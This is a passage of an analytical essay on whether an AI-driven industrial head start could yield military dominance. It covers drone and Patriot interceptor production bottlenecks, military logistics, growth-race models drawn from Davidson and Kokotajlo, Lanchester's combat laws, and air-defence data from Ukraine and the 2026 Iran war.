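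4. Testing and acceptance. In Ukraine, front-line units tell manufacturers directly what works. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, writes that this has cut product cycles to weeks. A peacetime army with formal trials takes far longer.

Magnets are the hardest of these problems. Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus, writes in *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that China makes 90% to 98% of the permanent magnets in drone motors and robot joints. China has tightened its export controls since 2025, and the magnet shortage halted production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid. The Pentagon began a "mine-to-magnet" programme in 2022, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports record investments in American rare-earth companies over the past year. Robots need the same magnets, so a country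 couldn't get around the shortage simply by building robots.

Urbanski estimates that Ukraine made about 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025, while Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, gives a figure of nearly 5 million drones. Ferguson puts production in mid-2026 at 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day. President Zelensky expects 10 million for the year, an average of about 27,000 a day, so either Ferguson's figure is already out of date or the target is ambitious.

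Ukraine reached this scale of drone production without AGI or unstaffed factories. It did so by spending 39.6% of its economy on defence, according to *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

Russia's drone output is easier to gauge from launches than from production figures. Russia fired more than 50,000 Shahed drones at Ukraine in 2025, or about 140 a day. A Shahed is a small propeller-driven aircraft that flies hundreds of kilometres and crashes into its target, so it takes far more industrial effort to build than a quadcopter.

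Ferguson expects Chinese manufacturers to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. Urbanski cites an estimate that China's civilian factories could make nearly a billion armed drones a year if the government ordered it, at least 65 times the top of Ferguson's range. China has the magnets, but it would also need explosives and detonators for a billion warheads, and existing chemical plants seem unlikely to be able to supply them.

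American drone output is tiny by comparison. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan for 300,000 military drones by 2027. By mid-2026 it had ordered 22,320 under its drone initiative and received fewer than 3,000, according to the RUSI commentary. Ukraine makes as many drones as the Pentagon ordered in a day or two. The gap is probably due to an American law that bars the military from buying drones with important Chinese parts, so suppliers have to find other sources first. Many of these suppliers are also new to military contracts. A shortage of workers can't explain a gap this large.

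### Building a Patriot interceptor

The PAC-3 MSE, which Lockheed Martin makes for the Patriot air defence system, destroys an incoming missile by flying straight into it, so it must be able to correct its course in the last instant. Giangreco (2026), in *L3Harris gets $4.7 billion deal to help boost Patriot interceptor production*, values one at about $4 million, the price of more than a hundred Shaheds. Several companies build the interceptor's main parts.

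1. Metal housings. Lockheed signed a contract with GM Defense, part of the carmaker General Motors, on 6 August 2026 and received the first batch on 28 August, as Defense Daily's *Lockheed Martin Gets GM Defense-Made PAC-3 MSE Components* reports. GM already had the casting and machining equipment, so almost nothing slowed it down.
2. Rocket motor. The motor burns solid propellant in two pulses, the second of which keeps energy in reserve for the end of the flight. Workers cast the propellant as a thick paste and leave it to harden for days. Factory space sets the pace. L3Harris, which makes the motors and the small thrusters that steer the missile, broke ground on two plants in Arkansas in June 2026 and expects both to be operating by 2027.
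3. Seeker. A radar in the nose finds the target during the final approach. Boeing intended to make 650 to 700 seekers in 2025 and then won contracts for up to 750 a year through 2030, according to Defense Archives' *Pentagon seeks over 300% increase in PAC-3 MSE production from Lockheed Martin*. Specialised machines and skills set the pace, and no other company makes the part.
4. Assembly, testing and acceptance. Lockheed joins the parts and tests the missile before the government accepts it. Certification matters more here than for a drone, because a guidance error too small to notice in a cheap drone would make an interceptor miss.

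The slowest step limits the output of the whole line. With 750 seekers a year, Lockheed can deliver at most 750 interceptors, even if GM and L3Harris make parts for thousands. The Army therefore began looking for a second seeker supplier, and Army Recognition reports that the Pentagon later reached an agreement to triple seeker production.

Actual output has grown slowly. Lockheed delivered 620 PAC-3 MSE interceptors in 2025, 20% more than the year before (Breaking Defense, 2026). In January 2026, Lockheed and the Pentagon agreed to raise capacity from about 600 a year to 2,000 within seven years. *Lockheed Martin to triple PAC-3 MSE missile output* (Singsit, 2026) gives 2030 as the date for tripling capacity.

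American and allied forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot missiles in five weeks of war against Iran, nearly three years of production, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026). The US Army and Navy requested 341 PAC-3 MSE Patriot interceptors for fiscal year 2026 and 3,203 for 2027, more than Lockheed will be able to build in a year even after it expands production.

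THAAD interceptors, which defend against ballistic missiles at higher altitudes, face the same problem. Lockheed plans to raise production from 96 a year to 400, but *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years* (Washington Examiner) cites an estimate that the Pentagon won't have replaced the ones it fired until the end of 2029.

### Orders and contracts

These figures partly reflect how hard missiles are to make, but the low starting point also reflects the Pentagon's choices about what to buy. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, told Breaking Defense that the planned 2,000 a year was probably "a reflection of the limits of the possible". Mark Cancian, also of CSIS, told Federal News Network (2026) that stocks of the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, will recover relatively quickly because the Pentagon has bought it steadily for years. He said stocks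 of Patriot and Tomahawk missiles will take four or five years to recover because the Pentagon had not been buying many.

Contractors have little reason to build ahead of orders. A missile factory has a handful of government customers, and it can't switch to another product if they stop buying. CSIS's *Reviving the Arsenal of Democracy* observes that companies haven't risked investing in extra capacity without firm targets and signed contracts. The Pentagon's preference for the lowest price had already removed most of the spare capacity.

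Contracts also take time to sign. The government awarded the first contract under the January framework agreement in April. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced the main award, worth up to $53.86 billion over seven years, on 29 July, nearly seven months after the framework agreement. Even this contract was "undefinitized", which lets work begin before the two sides settle the final terms. Lockheed has meanwhile discussed production in Europe. Sprenger (2026) reported in October, in *Lockheed eyes fresh PAC-3 interceptor production options for Ukraine, Europe*, that the company would probably work with the German firm Diehl but had not yet committed itself.

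More money doesn't always produce more missiles. In *The Defense Industrial Base Is Not Maxed Out*, a Boston Consulting Group white paper, Peddicord, Davis and colleagues (2026) argue that a lack of supplier capacity is only part of the problem and that the industry is badly organised for rapid expansion. Boston Consulting Group sells reorganisation, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. But the diagnosis has some support, since the Pentagon began looking for a second supplier of the missile's seeker, its scarcest part, only in 2025.

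So far, the American build-up has produced far more contracts than weapons. The Arkansas motor plants are still under construction, the extra seekers have only been agreed on, and most of the drones haven't arrived. The clearest success among the new suppliers is GM's batch of housings, which was made with existing equipment and workers.

### Getting supplies to the front

Forces cannot use a finished missile until it reaches a launcher. Planners forecast what the forces will need, depots store it, and ships, trains, aircraft and trucks carry it towards the front, with smaller vehicles taking it the last few miles. Repair crews return damaged equipment to service, which can add to an army's strength faster than new production does.

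AI has helped with planning for decades. During the 1991 Gulf War the US military used a program called DART to schedule transport for up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at a time. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that it produced in hours plans that would have taken weeks by older methods. DART sped up the planning but not the ships that carried the cargo.

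Forecasting is harder, because the largest errors come from politics. The Pentagon requested 341 interceptors, a number suited to a year of peace, and coalition forces then fired about five times that many Patriot missiles in five weeks. Better software could have estimated how many missiles a war with Iran would consume, but it couldn't have predicted whether the president would start one.

Depots are the easiest part of the military supply chain to automate because warehouses have level floors and standard shelves. The International Federation of Robotics counted 117,500 transport and logistics robots sold in 2025 across all industries, far more than the number of humanoids. An army could buy transport and logistics robots now, without waiting for AGI.

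The last few miles of a supply route to the front are the most dangerous. Ferguson describes a strip about 20 miles wide along the front in Ukraine where drones watch everything and people often survive for only minutes. A robot that carries ammunition across this strip doesn't have to be faster or cheaper than a truck to be useful, because no one dies if it is destroyed. Urbanski expects most military robots to do this sort of work, such as hauling supplies, scouting and clearing mines, instead of fighting.

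From late 2011 to 2014, the US Marine Corps tested two uncrewed K-MAX cargo helicopters in Afghanistan. They carried about 2,000 tonnes of supplies to remote bases, which kept some convoys off mined roads. This averaged a little over two tonnes a day, enough to matter to an outpost but very little for an army. One helicopter crashed in 2013 when its load began to swing. Neither faced enemy fighters or serious air defences, so the trial is weak evidence of how uncrewed cargo aircraft would perform over a front like Ukraine's.

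Repair may take the longest to automate. A robot on a production line handles the same part thousands of times, but every damaged vehicle is different, and today's humanoids stop when a sheet of metal lies at the wrong angle. CSIS's *Reindustrialization and Great Power Competition* lists both repair speed and production speed among the tests of whether a country can keep fighting.

An enemy can also attack the supply chain. Ukrainian drones have damaged enough of Russia's oil industry to force fuel rationing and bans on fuel exports. Good planning can distribute the remaining fuel, but it can't replace a burnt refinery. *Logistics Gray Swan*, published by Marine Corps University, argues that the United States could not sustain a large war on several fronts without major improvements in the military and the arms industry.

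### Which delays AI could remove

AI could speed up office work first. It could draft contracts, check designs, help new suppliers meet military standards and predict when a shortage of one company's seekers will delay other companies' missiles. This would help if the industry is poorly organised, as some complain, but the time saved would be limited. If AI had drafted the PAC-3 contracts overnight, Lockheed might have saved most of the seven months between the framework agreement and the main award, but the expansion will take four to seven years.

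Capable robots would remove a second group of delays. They could staff extra shifts, build the Arkansas plants faster and eventually repair vehicles. Some steps would still take as long as they do now. Propellant takes the same time to harden however many workers attend it, although a factory with twice as many moulds can harden twice as much. Such delays postpone the first missile but don't limit how many can eventually be made. An army can also run more flight tests at once, but it has to wait for results before it changes the design.

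Neither kind of AI would make a government order more weapons. In 2020, the United States could have bought more Patriot missiles with the factories and workers it already had. AI that made missiles cheaper would weaken the financial reason for buying so few, and a government that expected an industrial explosion might order early. Congress would still have to fund those orders.

Foreign control of materials also causes delays that AI can't simply remove. With enough robots and electricity, the United States could mine its own rare earths and make its own magnets. But it would need magnets to build the robots, and in 2026 nearly all of those magnets come from China. The United States would therefore take longer to turn a lead in AI into weapons than the growth models imply. China would face fewer obstacles if it led, since it already has the magnets and installs nine times as many robots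 as the United States.

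## From a head start to a military lead

### The value of a head start

Suppose two countries have industrial bases of the same size and, once they automate, the same doubling time *T*. One begins *L* years before the other. During the head start its output doubles *L*/*T* times while its rival's stays flat, so when the rival begins, the gap between them is:

output ratio = 2^(L/T)

From then on both countries double at the same pace, and the ratio stays the same.

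| Head start | Doubling time | Output ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 year | 4 |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 4 |

A six-month head start would produce the fourfold lead in Binder's two-year example only if industry doubled every three months, which is faster than his most optimistic estimate. In the early years, when electricity output might take four years to double, the same head start would put the leader only about 9% ahead.

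A country that starts with less industry has to make up the difference first. If its base is *b* times smaller than its rival's, it draws level after a head start of:

L = T × log₂(b)

Here log₂(b) is the number of doublings needed to grow *b*-fold. A country with half its rival's industry needs a head start of one doubling time to match it, and a country with a tenth needs 3.3 doubling times. Either would need another two doubling times to reach four times the rival's output.

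These ratios compare what countries produce, and arsenals change more slowly. Suppose each country starts with ten years' worth of weapons at the old rate of production and devotes a fixed share of its output to making more. If the leader's output starts doubling every year two years before its rival's does, the leader would be making four times as many weapons by the time the rival's output starts doubling, but its arsenal would be only 1.2 times as large. Three years later, its arsenal would be 2.5 times as large.

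The rival could also put a larger share of its output into weapons. If it spent 40% of its economy on defence, roughly as Ukraine does, and the leader spent 10%, they would build equal numbers of weapons despite a fourfold gap in output.

### Steady and accelerating growth

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If growth speeds up as the economy expands, as Davidson and Hadshar expect, the lead in output keeps widening even after both countries have started. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The car that enters the ramp three seconds earlier stays three seconds ahead, but the distance between the cars grows.

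Tom Davidson applies the idea to whole economies in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He uses a hyperbolic growth curve:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

*Y₀* is the starting output, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. The example below uses invented numbers, with the smaller economy starting at 3% growth a year and the larger at 4.5%.

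| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 273 | 143 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 1,500 | 250 | 6 |

The larger economy is about 11 years ahead throughout. Its output on this curve would become infinite soon after year 22, so the equation can describe only a limited period of acceleration.

Davidson gives a similar but finite example. At today's growth of about 3%, an economy 50% larger than its rival is 14 years ahead. If both economies later speed up until they double every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the larger economy produces 128 times as much as its rival. A country could therefore win such a race by starting out larger, even without a head start in AI, provided that its rival never copied its technology or traded with anyone else.

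### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson asks more broadly whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone. He assumes that AI automates physical and cognitive work and that growth then accelerates. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it tried to grow on its own, the countries that produce the other 75% could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country, or an alliance, needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

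He thinks either leading AI power might reach that point, and cites as precedent Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce just over 70% of world output. The same rise would give China two-thirds. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries, and a country that starts at 1% has far more room to grow than one that starts at 25%. An alliance is an easier route, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

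No country makes everything it would need, though. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, and a country that stopped trading would have to learn to build those machines itself. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts output to a third on both sides. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a government might accept the loss. But the losses might not be equal, and a leader that lost access to ASML while its rivals kept it could lose its lead.

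Davidson finds the spread of technology a more convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to invent, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When a company sells access to its AI, customers can train their own models on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart.

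To stop this, a government would have to ban its own companies from making some of their most profitable sales. AI that can direct physical work is most valuable where workers and factories already exist, and most of these are outside the United States. In Davidson's example, American AI tells German workers how to build advanced robots in existing German factories, and those robots then build the next generation in Germany. He expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if American AI is far ahead.

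Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He can imagine the United States and its allies keeping the technology from authoritarian countries by extending their export controls on AI chips. A small group that had seized power might also stop the spread by using obedient AI to run the government and block sales.

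An alliance that pulls ahead could also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold the alliance together, while a single country has a government to prevent such a split.

Resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Growth on Earth would eventually reach its limits, and the countries behind would catch up. But less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so far more is available in space. A country that had 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system's resources could keep its dominance after growth on Earth had stopped. It could increase its share only if early arrivals could claim a larger share of space resources than they had of world output, and Davidson leaves open whether they could.

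Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else. Suppose it had $1 trillion of physical capital and kept a monopoly on the best AI for nine months. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of capital, so the company would need to double its capital almost nine times to catch up, or about once a month. Davidson thinks this probably wouldn't happen, though he later came to find it more plausible.

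### How long a lead in AI would last

In the replies to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Kokotajlo argued that Davidson had overestimated how much rivals could copy, because spies, leaks and imitation work at human speed. If China's economy were advancing a hundred times faster than normal, American engineers would still need months or years to take apart a Chinese product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Secrets would also be safer, because foreign agencies can't place human spies in a research team made up entirely of AIs.

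Davidson answered that copying is easier than inventing because the copier starts with a working example, so AI that speeds up inventing should also speed up copying. He agreed that spying would decline but doubted that the decline would matter much. He thought OpenAI had probably helped competitors more by selling its o1 reasoning model and publishing information about it than spies had.

Kokotajlo assumed that only the leader had superintelligence, while Davidson assumed that China was six months behind and that Europe could buy AI from both powers. Davidson conceded that in a very rapid burst of AI progress, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that German companies using Chinese AI might not keep up. But he expected the burst to end, after which Germany would have access to AI about as good as the leader's.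 If industry still had years of rapid growth ahead, Germany could catch up during that time. Kokotajlo thought the burst of AI progress and the rapid industrial growth would overlap, leaving no such period for Germany to catch up.

Binder's figures support Davidson over Kokotajlo on this point. With existing technology, electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time, so a country six months behind in AI would have most of that period to catch up. Kokotajlo would be right only if AI invented much faster-growing kinds of industry within months.

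History offers some support for both. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. England, by contrast, passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints and expertise anyway. Kokotajlo argued that a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. This suggests that an industrial lead would be harder to keep than a lead in AI, because a country full of robot factories, mines and suppliers is a whole economy too.

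In his 2021 review, Kokotajlo withdrew a key part of the 2019 argument. He had assumed that a lead of a year or two would stay that long as progress sped up, which is true if each side relies on its own discoveries. But if 90% of the leader's progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, those discoveries speed up both sides. The leader still gets slightly further ahead, but its lead in time shrinks dramatically. In the head-start formula, if *L* shrinks as fast as *T*, faster growth gives the leader no additional advantage.

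### More output and better weapons

A country with a larger economy might have better weapons as well as more of them. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), suggest that a country with twice its rival's GDP could have a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance.

Kokotajlo's historical examples support the view that 30 years would be enough, at least in conventional war. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and fighter planes could easily beat those built 30 years earlier. He guesses that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the entire world of 1910.

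It is much less clear that doubling output would produce such a lead. One argument for a 30-year lead is that countries have recently doubled their output about once every 30 years, so a country with twice its rival's output would be about 30 years ahead. By the same reasoning, the United States, with an economy 15 times the size of Russia's, would be almost 120 years ahead in military technology, which it isn't. A larger economy can pay for more research, but other countries learn from the results. An economy can also grow without new discoveries by copying existing factories, as in Binder's model. A large technological lead would have to come mainly from AI doing research, which could begin before a country had built any extra factories.

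### The United States and China

American AI is ahead, but estimates of the lead vary. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months from 2023 to late 2025, with an average of seven. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford University's finding that the gap has "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. These results may be compatible, because a small difference in test scores can take months to make up.

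Open-weight models, which anyone can download, provide another clue because they include many of China's best. Epoch AI finds that they have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. But *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones, possibly because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The Chinese company Moonshot released a rival model ten weeks later.

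If the United States began automating seven months before China and each country's industrial base then doubled every year, the head start would multiply the US base by 1.5 relative to China's. China would cancel that advantage if it started with a base 1.5 times as large.

Whether China has such an advantage depends on the measure. China produces about 20% of world GDP, less than the United States, but GDP includes restaurants and law firms, which would be of little use for building missiles. China's ninefold lead in new industrial robots, on the other hand, exaggerates its advantage because it leaves out most of the machinery each country already has.

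Suppose, for illustration, that China's usable industrial base is twice America's. If industrial output doubled every year, the United States would still produce only three-quarters as much as China after a seven-month head start. If output doubled every three months, the same head start would let the United States produce two and a half times as much as China. A lead in AI therefore matters more, relative to existing factories, when industry grows faster.

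A country's lead in the best AI may also overstate its head start in industry. A factory only needs AI that is good enough for the work, and cheaper models may reach that level soon after the leading ones. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are already capable enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. This would suit China, whose open AI strategy reinforces its industrial dominance, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). A seven-month American lead in AI could disappear before companies obtained building permits.

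China may also have an advantage in practical knowledge. In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, Wang argues that blueprints are hard to follow without the experience that went into them, and that America's industrial base has declined, except in semiconductors. AI could learn some of this practical knowledge by watching people work, but China has more factory workers to learn from.

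### Fast builders and small states

Davidson and MacAskill raise the possibility that authoritarian countries could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. One plausible reason is that their governments can hold down consumption and override objections to new factories. Binder calculates that an economy doubles in about a year if it reinvests all its output, and in 20 months if it reinvests half. Suppose a democracy with a two-year head start reinvested half, and an authoritarian rival of equal size reinvested everything. The rival would catch up three years after it began, and then pull ahead.

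This example probably exaggerates the difference. Binder expects competition to make countries reinvest most of their output, and democracies have accepted rationing in wartime. A government could also build the wrong things quickly. Still, a lasting difference in growth rates would eventually outweigh any fixed head start, so slow permits could set a country back more than a few months' delay in AI would.

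A country could also fall behind by choice. Binder warns that if the United States gave up automated industry and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base.

Small states might try to gain power by allowing what larger countries restrict, since automated arms factories wouldn't need a large population. Hammes predicted in *Technological Change and the Fourth Industrial Revolution* that new technologies, including robotics and 3D printing, would spread military power to smaller actors. But a small state would start far behind. If its economy were one-fiftieth the size of its rival's, roughly Israel's position relative to the United States, it would have to double every year for more than five and a half years to catch up.

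In his exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo suggested that even Israel might outgrow the rest of the world if it had a six-month lead in AI and nobody attacked or embargoed it. Israel's industry would have to double about once a month just to match that of the United States within those six months.

Foreign companies could speed this up by bringing their own machines and money. But they would own the factories, and their home governments could press them to stop supplying the host. A small state with permissive rules might become rich this way, but it would have trouble using the factories to build independent military power.

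## What greater output buys in a conventional war

### Lanchester's square law

A country that automated its industry first could end up with several times as many weapons as its rival. The classic model of what such a lead is worth in battle comes from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published it during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, explains it with two forces, Red and Green, whose units can all see and shoot at one another. *R* and *G* are the numbers still fighting. Each Red unit destroys *r* Green units an hour, and each Green unit destroys *g* Red units:

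dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Each side loses units at a rate that depends on how many enemies are shooting at it. From these two equations it follows that one quantity stays the same throughout the battle:

rR² − gG² = constant

Red wins if this value is positive, and Green wins if it is negative. A side's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its number of units. The number is squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it takes over more units.

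Suppose Red has 200 tanks and Green has 100, but each Green tank is three times as effective. Red's strength is 200², or 40,000, and Green's is 3 × 100², or 30,000. Red wins with 100 tanks left, the square root of the 10,000 difference.

By this rule, a fourfold advantage in numbers would offset a sixteenfold disadvantage in quality. But a head start takes years to produce that large a numerical advantage. In the earlier example of a two-year head start, the leader's arsenal was at first only 1.2 times as large as its rival's, which would offset a 1.4-fold disadvantage in quality. Three years later it was 2.5 times as large, enough to offset a sixfold disadvantage.

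### Where the law fails

The square law assumes that the whole force fights at once. If Green can meet Red's tanks in two separate groups of 100, it has about 82 tanks left after the first fight and 58 after the second, so it wins, whereas it would have lost all its tanks fighting all 200 at once. A huge arsenal is much less useful if limits on ports, roads or fuel mean only part of it can reach the battle at a time.

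Both sides also have to see their targets. A gun firing blindly into a wood hits more tanks if the wood holds more of them, so a larger force takes heavier losses, and strength grows only in proportion to numbers. MacKay finds a similar effect when a few excellent units face many poor ones, because the excellent units always have targets while most of the poor ones can't get into position to fire.

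Short range can also make a defender's numbers much less useful. In the drone battles simulated in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), the attacking swarm fought as if it were 10 to 100 times larger when the defenders' weapons fell short of a critical range. The basic equations also leave out reinforcements, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) points out, although an automated arms industry would help most by replacing losses.

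Lanchester's square law fits real battles poorly, including the 1943 tank battle at Kursk. MacKay cites an analysis of many battles which found that strength grew with numbers to the power of about 0.7 instead of 2. On that estimate, doubling a force makes it only about 60% stronger, so doubling its effectiveness would help more. Battle records are an unfair test of Lanchester's equations because they mostly describe series of small engagements, but wars mostly consist of such engagements too.

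### Production and victory in past wars

The Second World War is the usual example of victory through production. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 military aircraft, more than Germany and Japan combined. German output also peaked that year. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*, the official American study of the bombing campaign, the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942. Germany still lost control of the air, partly because it ran short of fuel and trained pilots.

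France fell in six weeks in 1940, even though the Allies had more tanks than Germany. MacKay recounts that Winston Churchill asked the French command where its strategic reserve was and was told that it had none.

The political scientist Stephen Biddle made the best-known case against predicting victory by counting weapons in *Military Power* (2004). In the twentieth-century wars he compared, the side with the larger population or army won only about half the time, and the side with the larger economy won about six times in ten. Biddle argues that modern firepower is so deadly that success depends mainly on how well an army uses cover, spreads out, keeps reserves and coordinates its infantry, tanks and artillery. One of his cases is Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when British forces with far more tanks and aircraft attacked a deep German defence in Normandy. They gained about seven miles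 and lost hundreds of tanks.

Michael Beckley's *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness* (2010) gives more weight to economic strength. It found that more developed states fought better across several hundred battles, and that wealth explained much of the apparent advantage of democracy and education. An automated country would be very rich per person, but none of the countries in such data grew rich within a few years while its officers were still trained for an older kind of war.

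If AI could command troops well, skill might become as easy to copy as software, which would weaken Biddle's objection. But armed forces would still have to adopt the AI. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, worries in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that American companies will make the breakthroughs while the American government is slow to use them. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with security officials, quotes former Navy secretary Richard Danzig comparing a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the American military to have more difficulty adopting physical autonomous systems than AI for intelligence and decision support.

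Abundance may even make adoption worse. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) argues that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards deadlier choices than those made in well-funded Western procurement. Ukraine is a difficult case for this view because it is short of almost everything yet builds drones by the million.

### Cheap drones over Ukraine

In October 2026 Ukrainian forces shot down more than 8,000 drones and missiles and neutralised another 43,000 small battlefield drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). The share they stop varies greatly by weapon type. The table uses Ukrainian military figures from Libertad Digital's *Ucrania dispara su eficiencia en defensa aérea* (2026), UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* and The New Voice of Ukraine's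 *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

| Russian weapon | Period in 2026 | Launched | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet and Molniya drones at the front | 29 October to 4 November | 7,947 | 91% |
| Propeller-driven Shaheds and decoys | 22 to 28 November | about 800 | 91% |
| Jet-powered Shaheds | 22 to 28 November | 1,126 | 77% |
| Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | September to November | about 325 | 8% |

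Ukraine stopped 91% of Russian drones at the front in one week, but more than 700 still got through. A basic Molniya drone costs about $1,500, so Russia can afford to lose most of them. If Russia launched twice as many, Ukraine would have to stop more than 95% to keep the damage the same.

Ballistic missiles are far more expensive than drones, but nearly all of them got through. Ukraine needs Patriot interceptors to stop them and has very few. President Zelensky complained in UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026) that the United States was giving priority to the Middle East. Attackers and defenders therefore still need expensive missiles, even with cheap drones available.

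For a while, Ukraine made it cheaper to shoot down a Shahed drone than to build one. Interceptor drones that cost $2,000 each destroyed 1,704 Shaheds in January 2026, about 70% of those shot down, according to Defense Brief's *(Early) Lessons from Iran*. Even if Ukraine used three interceptors for every Shahed, it would spend $6,000 to destroy a weapon worth tens of thousands.

Russia responded with faster drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and that the share Ukraine stopped began to fall. Some of the new drones were too fast for the interceptors that had worked in the spring. Ukraine now has to develop and mass-produce faster interceptors.

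This cycle is a problem for the simple industrial argument. Binder's model assumes that factories make more of what they already make, but a country that had stockpiled interceptors in the spring would have found them much less useful by August. A larger industrial base would help most if it could also change its products every few months.

Small improvements in AI can also be worth as much as a large increase in production. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told ChinaTalk that average Ukrainian drone pilots hit their targets 15% to 20% of the time, and elite pilots up to 75%. With AI that steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, pilots hit more than 80% of the time after half an hour of training, even if jamming cuts the radio link. An army of average pilots would get at least four times as many hits from the same drones. A two-year head start in factories that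 double their output every year would give it the same increase.

### Interceptor stocks in the war with Iran

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones across the Middle East. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles between 1 and 8 March, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. CSIS judges that Iran used its drones more to disrupt infrastructure and make defenders use up expensive interceptors than to cause direct military damage.

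Israel stopped almost 90% of the 650 medium-range missiles that Iran fired at it, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Park reports in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that some attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases but didn't reduce American and allied operations. Iran's mass attack still badly depleted its enemies' interceptor stocks.

The United States had about 2,330 of its newest Patriot interceptors before the war and used 1,060 to 1,430 of them in the first 39 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). By late July, CSIS analysts estimated that only 759 to 827 remained (Korte 2026). Officials told the *New York Times* that the figure was just under 1,700, which El Balad repeated in December. The true number is secret, and the two estimates may cover different versions of the missile.

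Some allies were in a worse position. Fox News cites estimates that Bahrain used as much as 87% of its Patriot missiles, while Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates used about 75% of theirs. Israel appears to have let some cluster munitions through to save its best interceptors.

Analysts in Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* (2026) estimated that each interception cost 20 times as much as the drone. At that ratio, a defender spending the same share of its economy as the attacker would need 20 times the attacker's output to keep up. But CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains that defenders generally kept their best interceptors for missiles and used helicopters, aircraft and short-range weapons against drones. The popular picture of defenders firing $4 million Patriots at cheap drones is therefore partly wrong.

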